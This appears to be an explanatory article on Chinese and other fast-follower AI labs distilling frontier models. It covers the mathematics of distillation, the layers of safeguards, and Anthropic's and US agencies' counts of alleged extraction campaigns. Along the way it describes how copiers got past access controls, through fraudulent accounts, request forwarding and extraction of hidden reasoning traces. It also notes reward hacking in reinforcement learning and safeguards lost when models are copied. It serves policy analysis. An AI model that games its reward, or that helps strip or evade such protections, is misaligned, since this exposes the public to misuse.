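# Free-riding by fast followers on frontier AI labs' safety research and safeguards

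## What is free-riding on another AI lab's safety work?

Free-riding means benefiting from something that others paid for without contributing to its cost. The companies with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models accuse close rivals of copying abilities that cost large sums to develop, while spending little on the tests and protections that the leaders attach to those abilities. OpenAI made this accusation in a February 2026 memo to a US House of Representatives committee, writing that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

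OpenAI's phrase refers to capabilities, meaning what a model can do, such as write software or find security flaws. OpenAI then raises safety in the memo, warning that safeguards are often lost when one company copies another's capabilities, and much of the dispute is about that claim.

### Leaders, followers and prices

A leader, or frontier lab, is a developer whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) counted OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the three leading American companies. She heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

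A fast follower reaches capabilities similar to a frontier lab's some months later, usually at lower cost. Most of the followers in the present dispute are Chinese. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a rotating group of dozens of Chinese ones. Not all followers are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) plots Amazon's Ergo alongside Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro among the models that trail the frontier.

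Both of those are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), run the models on their own machines and alter them. Customers of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can see what they ask and refuse to serve them. Many followers release their weights, but a fast follower can also keep its model closed.

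As followers catch up, their models become near substitutes for the leaders' models, and the companies compete mainly on price. Economists call this commoditization. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) presents cheap open models as a threat to the American bet on frontier systems, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar view from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Commoditization can make it harder for the leader to fund safety work, because a buyer who regards two models as interchangeable has no reason to pay extra for the one whose maker spent more on testing, unless the buyer wants the testing.

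### Public goods and externalities

Ten households share a private lane, and one of them pays a contractor to grit it when it freezes. Everyone then drives on it safely. The gritted lane is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for others and nobody can easily shut others out. The nine households that use it without contributing are free riders. Their driving on the grit does no harm, but each household would rather let another one pay, and in some winters nobody calls the contractor.

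Now suppose that one household saves money by not repairing a broken gutter. Water drips onto the lane and freezes, and a passing cyclist slips and falls. The cyclist's injury is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who made the decision. The household may also be free-riding on the grit, but that is a separate fault, and collecting its share of the contractor's bill would not fix the gutter.

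Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that knowledge about making models safe tends to spread through the field and benefit people who did not pay for it, while the costs stay with whoever does the work. However, they add that the computers, money and specialists used in safety work are ordinary private resources, and a lab that uses them for safety cannot use them for anything else.

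### What counts as a safeguard

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a particular model. Developers put them in layers:

- Refusal training: the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, for instance for help with a biological weapon.
- Input and output filters: separate programs check what the user asks and what the model answers, and block what looks harmful.
- Account monitoring: the developer watches for signs of misuse across a customer's requests and can close the account.
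- Restricted access: the developer limits who may use a model, for example by verifying identities or by refusing service in certain countries.
- Testing before release: staff or outside experts measure whether the model can do dangerous things and try to defeat its protections, and the developer may delay the launch until the results are acceptable.

Developers use several layers because none is reliable alone. Rewording a request can sometimes get past refusal training, but a filter may still catch the answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that some thirty governments and international bodies helped to guide, calls this "defence-in-depth", a military term. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a technical paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, treats training as the first line of defence and separate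 filters as standard practice at the frontier. Many labs also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Under a typical clause, the developer will add specified protections if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a weapon capable of mass casualties.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. Filters, account monitoring and access limits operate on the developer's own service, so they protect only the copies of the model that the developer runs. Testing changes the product only if the developer acts on the results.

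Safety research, unlike a safeguard, is knowledge about how to test models and make them safer. A filter on a company's servers uses computing power on every request, but a rival can learn how to build one just by reading a paper that explains it. Much of the confusion about who is free-riding on what comes from this difference.

### Three situations under one name

People use "free-riding on safety" for at least three situations, in which different parties gain and pay.

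A follower may use safety research that a leader has published. Suppose a leader describes a better way to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, and a follower builds it into its own product. The follower gains a protection without paying for the research. This is free-riding in the textbook sense, but it benefits the follower's customers and the people whom an attacker would otherwise have harmed. The leader paid for the research but still has full use of it, and loses at most a selling point.

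If free-riding does harm, it does so by discouraging labs from funding research whose benefits rivals would share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, gives this as a reason to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety research, since the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others. Sharing safety research may also help rivals more than the leading lab intended. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why labs keep findings to themselves, points out that some safety findings also help a rival build a more capable model. The public benefits only if developers use the research. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, starts from the worry that cautious labs will adopt new safety methods and slow down while reckless ones ignore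 them and speed up. Those reckless labs would not be free-riding on the research, though everyone would be better off if they did.

A follower may instead copy capabilities and leave off the safeguards. Followers accused of this are usually said to have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower saves time and money, and its customers get a cheaper model. The leader loses sales to a product that its own spending helped to create. The public bears the added risk that someone will use the unprotected model for an attack, whose victims would have had no part in either company's decision. The follower is free-riding on the leader's capabilities and creating an externality, but strictly speaking it is not free-riding on safety work, because it did not copy the safeguards. A follower that distilled a leader's model and then added sound filters and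 tests of its own might still owe the leader something commercially, but it would have spared the public most of the extra danger.

The accusers allege different things. OpenAI's memo described safeguards being lost. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further in April 2026 and wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Proof of neglect would not establish deliberate removal, or vice versa. All three parties have an interest in the matter, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that compete with the followers' and the US government regards China as a rival in AI. Anthropic also describes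 distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique, which labs apply to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In the last situation, a follower benefits from public trust that the leading labs helped to build. Suppose the leaders' products cause few visible disasters, partly because of the care the labs take, and businesses and governments grow comfortable with AI in general. The follower then gains customers who might otherwise have hesitated, and perhaps lighter attention from regulators. The leaders spend money on safeguards and may still suffer if the follower's model causes a scandal. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back adoption, and a frightened customer may not distinguish between one company's chatbot and another's. Other companies' customers would also lose out if they gave up a useful tool over a fault that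 it did not have. This shared trust is difficult to observe, and a follower may equally have earned its reputation through its own good conduct.

These distinctions matter for policy because the remedies can conflict. A government worried about underfunded research might pay for more of it and publish the results for every developer to use, while one worried about unprotected copies might want leading labs to reveal less. A single policy against "free-riding" could easily discourage the sharing that makes followers safer.

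### The claim as a chain

The more serious charge, that followers copy capabilities and put the public at risk, rests on four statements:

1. A follower can copy a leader's capabilities cheaply.
2. The leader's safeguards do not come with them.
3. Safeguards cost enough to influence what a developer does.
4. Followers therefore leave them off.

Any of the four can fail while the others stand, and what a government or a lab should do depends on which.

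Toner told the senators that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation, which is only one part of a longer training process, and that it is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep pace. The American agencies gave distillation a much larger role, calling it "the core, not merely a supplement" of the six companies' approach, as The Next Web reported. If Toner is right, a follower with weak safeguards still endangers people, but it gained most of its capabilities through its own research and other sources, so blocking distillation would protect people only a little.

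Whether safeguards transfer along with capabilities may depend on the layer. A student model learns from a teacher's answers, some of which may be refusals, so it could in principle learn some caution too. The leader's server-side filters and account monitoring cannot transfer this way, so a follower that wants them has to build its own.

Safety filters need extra computing power, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* warns that filters which read text can also add considerable delay. It proposes monitoring the model's internal activity as a promising alternative. Testing takes specialists and weeks of time, which matter more when a lead lasts only months. But even an expensive safeguard can be a small share of what a company spends on training and running a model. In that case, leaving it out would not make the product noticeably cheaper, and the follower would gain little.

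The "therefore" in the last statement may not hold for every company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses build products on a provider's AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even when no law requires it. But this incentive covers only harms that affect customers, and the victims of cyberattacks are often not customers. A follower may also have thin safeguards for reasons unrelated to cost. It may lack specialists, judge the danger to be small, or release its weights and so give up control over how others run the model. Cheaper safeguards would not change such a company's behaviour.

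## How does a follower copy a leading model's capabilities?

A developer builds a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering questions. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the base model on example answers and usually adds reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A follower can save effort by reading how other labs ran these stages, by starting from weights another developer released, or by distillation, and it can combine all three.

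### Published methods and open weights

The cheapest way for a follower to copy a leading model's capabilities is to read published research. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more computing power). It argues that labs short of computing power are unlikely to invent new methods faster than labs with plenty, but can replicate what others have found.

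Followers also publish their methods and learn from one another. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula and settings that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model of the same name with reinforcement learning. It also describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped, which may help readers avoid the same failures. The developer of Solar Open 2 adapted methods published by DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains where the developer departed from them.

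A follower can skip pre-training by starting from a model with open weights and training it further. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes Western companies building products on Chinese models in this way. But the leaders keep their best models closed, so a follower that starts from open weights begins at the level of the best open model and has to close the remaining gap by other means.

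### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter article about large language models (LLMs), contrasts today's loose use of "distillation" with the original meaning, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities.

Distillation was originally a way for a company to shrink its own models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to transfer what a large network has learned to one small enough to serve many users. The small network is trained on the probabilities the large one assigns to every answer, including the wrong ones. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than the chance of it showing a carrot. From these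 probabilities, the small network learns which things resemble each other, as well as which answer is right.

A language model likewise gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a fragment of a word). It first computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for each word $i$, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

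$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely words count for more in training. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for word $i$ and $q_i$ the student's, both at the same temperature, the student's loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

This is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Where the correct answer $c$ is known, Hinton and colleagues recommended adding a second term for it, usually with a small weight $\lambda$:

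$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2 L_{\text{soft}} - \lambda \log q_c^{(T=1)}$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for raising the temperature, which shrinks the first term's training signal by about the same factor. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained without its help made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another test, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training images. After one setting was adjusted to correct for the missing digit, the network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

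An invented example shows what the student gains. Suppose a text begins "She poured the tea into the", and only three words can follow. Before training, the student gives "shoe" a probability of 0.30. The last two columns show how strongly one training step raises or lowers the student's score for each word, at a temperature of 1. When the student matches probabilities, each value is the teacher's probability minus the student's. When the student sees only the word the teacher wrote, "cup", the calculation replaces the teacher's probabilities with 1 for "cup" and 0 for the other words.

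| Next word | Teacher | Student | Change when matching probabilities | Change when learning from the written word "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| mug | 0.29 | 0.20 | +0.09 | −0.20 |
| shoe | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

The loss for matching probabilities is −(0.70 log 0.50 + 0.29 log 0.20 + 0.01 log 0.30), or about 0.96, and it would fall to 0.65 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The student learns that "mug" is a good alternative and "shoe" is not, whereas it would learn from the written word alone that both are wrong. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.567, 0.365 and 0.068, so training would give more weight to the difference between the unlikely words.

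A follower could recover the missing information by asking for the same completion many times, since "mug" would appear in about 29 of every 100 answers. But one set of probabilities gives the same information at once, and a long answer has far too many possible continuations to sample.

Labs now often reverse the order of work, in what researchers call on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer first, and the teacher then supplies its probabilities at each point in that answer. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain the reason: a student that has studied only the teacher's answers gets no guidance on how to continue after a mistake of its own. A common loss for this purpose is

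$$L_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

which penalises the student for favouring words that the teacher considers unlikely. In the tea example it comes to about 0.78, and "shoe" is responsible for all of the penalty.

Much distillation is routine and involves no rival's model. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving one of the company's small models, which initially scored 55.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation from a larger Qwen model reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

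Labs also train separate specialist models in subjects such as coding and mathematics, then distil them into one model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that in one industrial test with six specialists, the combined model kept 97.0% of the specialists' average improvement, while the best method that merged their weights directly kept 42.3%. DeepSeek distilled more than ten such specialists into its V4 model, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

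A follower can rarely train its model to match a closed rival's probabilities, because commercial services return text and usually hide the probabilities behind it. Different models also divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not line up. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) notes that the usual token-by-token methods assume a shared vocabulary, and proposes a method that does not need one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities, though its tokens may still differ from those of the follower's model.

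### Training on written answers

Text alone is enough for a simpler kind of distillation. The follower collects questions and the teacher's answers, then fine-tunes its own model on them. For a question $x$ and an answer made up of the words $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability of each word the teacher wrote, given the question and the words before it. The last column of the tea example shows one step of this.

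Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed the method for machine translation. They reasoned that a student should ideally match the teacher's probability for every possible translation of a sentence, but there are far too many to list. Instead, they trained the student on only the best translation that a search could find. For German to English, that translation held on average 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Training on it still worked better than matching probabilities word by word for English to German, and about equally well for Thai to English. Written answers therefore omit most of what the teacher could reveal, but the omitted part may not matter much for a given task.

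After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, several small teams fine-tuned open models on its answers, and some announced that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

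On a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, however, broad training on ChatGPT's conversations lowered the largest base model's score from 20 to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. The imitator had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and habit of writing lists, and the raters had often missed its errors. When the researchers instead trained the same base model on about 6,000 questions and answers resembling the test, all written by ChatGPT, it scored 27.

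Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a follower could copy a narrow skill but not general ability, and that a better base model helped far more than further imitation. They acknowledged using only simple data collection methods and plain fine-tuning.

A follower can also train on a leader's answers without planning to. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in its base model's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add such text deliberately. DeepSeek has a motive to say this, but answers from popular chatbots are now common on the web. Traces of a leader's style in a rival's model are therefore weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

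### Training on reasoning traces

Newer models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. If the follower can obtain the trace $r$ as well as the answer $y$, it trains the student on both:

$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_t \log q(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) - \sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

Here $r_{<t}$ is the part of the trace before word $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the corresponding part of the answer. The formula is the previous one applied to a longer text, but the student can learn much more from the longer text. A bare answer of "17" to a hard problem teaches the student little except the number. A trace divides the problem into steps, each fairly predictable from the ones before, and may also include checks and corrections that the student can reuse on other problems.

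DeepSeek generated 800,000 examples with its R1 model and fine-tuned several open Qwen and Llama models on them, without any reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, it solved 47.0%.

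These results only partly reverse the 2023 findings. The students began from stronger base models, and the traces taught a method of working that short chat answers had left out. Some of the division between skill and knowledge remained. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not reason at length. On graduate-level science questions, which also require a lot of knowledge, the student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

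DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested distillation from commercial models. It used traces from smaller models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Llama model scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone and between 51.8% and 54.8% after training on traces, depending on the teacher. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the gain was much smaller, from 11.3% to between 12.1% and 16.3%. Training on summaries of the traces also helped, but less than training on full traces.

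*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which proposes a defence against copying, includes a similar comparison across three small students:

| Student model | GSM8K, final answers only | GSM8K, full traces | MATH, final answers only | MATH, full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 30.1% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2% | 57.7% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
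| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.1% | 74.9% | 10.4% | 44.2% |

"Final answers only" is an extreme case because a chatbot normally explains its answer. The table therefore probably overstates what a follower would lose if a service hid its traces.

The teacher model can be open-weight or come from outside the US. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to teach others, so a developer can distil without using Claude or GPT. Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that pre-trained its own model, Inkling, and began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

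### Using the teacher as examiner

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the attempts. A leader's model can supply both, and the student never has to imitate its answers. In the method that DeepSeek used for R1, the student writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The training then computes how far each answer stands above or below the group:

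$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the student writes four answers and the examiner gives one a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the good answer gets a value of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes answers like the good one more likely and answers like the others less likely.

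The advantage of having the teacher grade the student, rather than just collecting the teacher's answers, is that the student gets feedback on its own attempts, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation also does this, but here the follower needs only a written grade from the teacher, not its probabilities.

Answers in mathematics and programming can often be checked without another model to judge them. DeepSeek checked R1's mathematical answers against known solutions and ran its programs on test cases. A model's judgement is more useful for open-ended work, such as writing or giving advice, where no simple check exists. To train a model that scores helpfulness, DeepSeek had its own earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers, and kept 66,000 of the pairs.

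Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a set of criteria and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It counts this use among more than 16 million exchanges that it attributes to three Chinese labs. It adds that copiers may want a model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

Grades from a model are also easier to exploit than a fixed check. The student may learn to give answers that score higher without being better, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek found that this got worse with longer training, so it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

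### What copying cannot supply

A weak base model limits how much a teacher can improve it. After training on full traces, the Qwen student in the table above scored 44.2% on the harder test, while the smaller Llama, which has only slightly fewer parameters, scored 8.2%. Reinforcement learning also depends on the base model. When DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate on AIME. DeepSeek saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 to 671 billion parameters.

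The strongest teacher is not always the best one. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which stronger teachers at first improved a student of fixed size and training budget, then made it worse as the gap between teacher and student widened. A follower with a small model may therefore learn little more from a leader's newest system than from an older one.

Open weights can provide a good base model, as they did for DeepSeek's student models. A follower that wants a better base than anyone has released must pre-train its own, which takes far more computing power than fine-tuning. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, with reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, some tens of thousands of tokens long. A rival's model might have written the questions or marked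 the answers, but DeepSeek would still have had to generate every answer on its own chips.

Large-scale distillation also requires engineering. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a teacher produces more than 100,000 scores for every position in every answer, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as prohibitive to store even on disk. DeepSeek's engineers instead saved a compact internal state from each teacher and rebuilt the scores from it during training. Solar Open 2 had twelve specialist teachers of 250 billion parameters each, which could not all fit on the processors at once, so its developer kept them in ordinary memory and loaded them one at a time. Neither problem arises when a follower fine-tunes on a file of written answers, which is one reason that method is so accessible.

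A teacher's ability also limits what imitation alone can achieve, though not strictly. In the *Branch and Consolidate* experiment, the combined model outdid one of its six teachers. A follower can also use reinforcement learning after distillation. DeepSeek didn't do this with its student models, but expected that it would have improved them substantially. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a 2026 essay, treats a leading model's outputs as an efficient way to start a model reasoning and attributes most later progress to other work. DeepSeek likewise wrote that going beyond existing levels of intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

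## How much have followers gained from copying, and how far behind are they?

Outsiders cannot see what went into a follower's model. The leading labs can count the requests they believe a follower sent them, and testers can compare the finished models, but researchers have to estimate how much those requests contributed to the follower's model.

### What Anthropic has counted

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges, each consisting of a request to Claude and Claude's answer. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million, sent between 22 April and 5 June, in a letter to two US senators on which The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported. The figures in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence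 report September 2026* (2026) are much larger:

| Company | February disclosure | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
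| MiniMax | 13 million | no new count | |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges. The June figure for Alibaba covers some of the same weeks, so adding it would count many exchanges twice.

Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, shared payment methods. Other companies and governments corroborate parts of the story, but nobody has independently checked the totals, as the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

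Many of the exchanges were probably never used as training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed the answers off as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the results. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which may have been valuable but is not distillation.

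The counts also exclude any campaigns that targeted other companies' models or that Anthropic did not detect. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, but Anthropic gives no total for those.

### The claim that copying is the core of the strategy

The NSA, the FBI and the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the sources. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the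 distilled data.

The agencies base their claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can run a large, sophisticated campaign for something that contributes only modestly to its product. To show that distillation was the core, the agencies would need to compare its contribution with that of the companies' other development work.

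The dates in the advisory also conflict. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve came out after both: Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, for instance, dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 2025.

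DeepSeek published updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. This would explain only some of the list, because the agencies date the activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, whereas GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September.

The error matters most for the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous for reasoning at low cost. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the only listed models that clearly predate R1, did not produce long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1 did and was available by December 2024, but it is not on the list. The advisory therefore includes no plausible teacher model for R1's reasoning ability.

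DeepSeek may still have copied. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning traces when R1 came out. These allegations fit the timeline better than the agencies' list does.

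The entry for Moonshot is also open to question. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open models, thinks the timing is too tight given how long training takes. He wrote that Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher model on either Kimi K3 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The agencies may, however, have unpublished intelligence. Their list of Moonshot's sources also includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's own open-weight models.

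### From exchanges to training data

Converting exchanges into tokens allows a comparison with the data that developers normally use, but the result depends heavily on how long an exchange is. Taken literally, the agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" implies roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. Lambert, in Interconnects, assumed 10,000 to 25,000, which is plausible for long programming tasks. Epoch AI put MiniMax's total at perhaps 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange.

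| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February (150,000) | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February (16.4 million) | 16 billion | 164 billion | 410 billion |
| Alibaba, September (151 million) | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |

The February total for Moonshot and MiniMax is between 0.1% and 2.8% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. Alibaba's total is between 1% and 26%, but the upper end is almost certainly too high. Programming tools usually resend the earlier conversation with every request, so a simple count includes the same text many times. Developers also throw away many of the answers they collect. Copied answers could not have replaced pre-training for any of these companies.

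Fine-tuning needs far less data. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert helped develop, used 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning, and he thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model. By this standard, MiniMax and Alibaba had plenty of data, even if their exchanges were short.

DeepSeek's February count is small, at less than a fifth of the number of examples it generated with R1 for its own student models. Lambert expected the February exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4. The July count is much larger, at 12.1 million, but those exchanges came after V4's release and could only have helped a later model.

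### How much the copied data helped

Epoch AI has made the most explicit attempt to quantify the advantage followers gain from distillation. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's author guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. For example, if copying made a follower's computing power three times as effective, the follower would still be at roughly a threefold disadvantage.

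The author acknowledges that the evidence for this guess is thin. After DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, those models reached scores on graduate-level science questions that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training. Their scores on competition mathematics would have taken several orders of magnitude more. This wide gap suggests that neither test measures general ability well. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

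In its September report, Anthropic claims that distillation in its own experiments produced "significant uplift" in areas such as coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It gives no figure for the improvement. Anthropic is well placed to run such experiments, but it also has a commercial interest in the results.

Several researchers think the followers would have managed almost as well without American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI developer that itself trains on other models' outputs, argues that a developer can start reinforcement learning without a rival's traces. It can have its model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts, though this takes more computing power. According to the essay, the harder work is building varied practice tasks that a model cannot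 cheat on and grading the results reliably, and a rival's answers help little with either.

The Zyphra researcher also notes that American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for worked solutions by human experts, and suggests that China could build a similar industry. A commentator who visited the leading Chinese labs reached a similar conclusion in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, though he found that China has no such industry yet. One team told him it had tried local data vendors and found the quality poor. He expected that an end to distillation would set Chinese labs back temporarily.

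He also expected independent labs, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, to suffer most, because companies like Alibaba can draw on data from their other businesses. But if Anthropic's later figures are right, Alibaba was the heaviest user of Claude. It may have needed outside data more than he thought, or copying may have been so cheap that Alibaba did it anyway.

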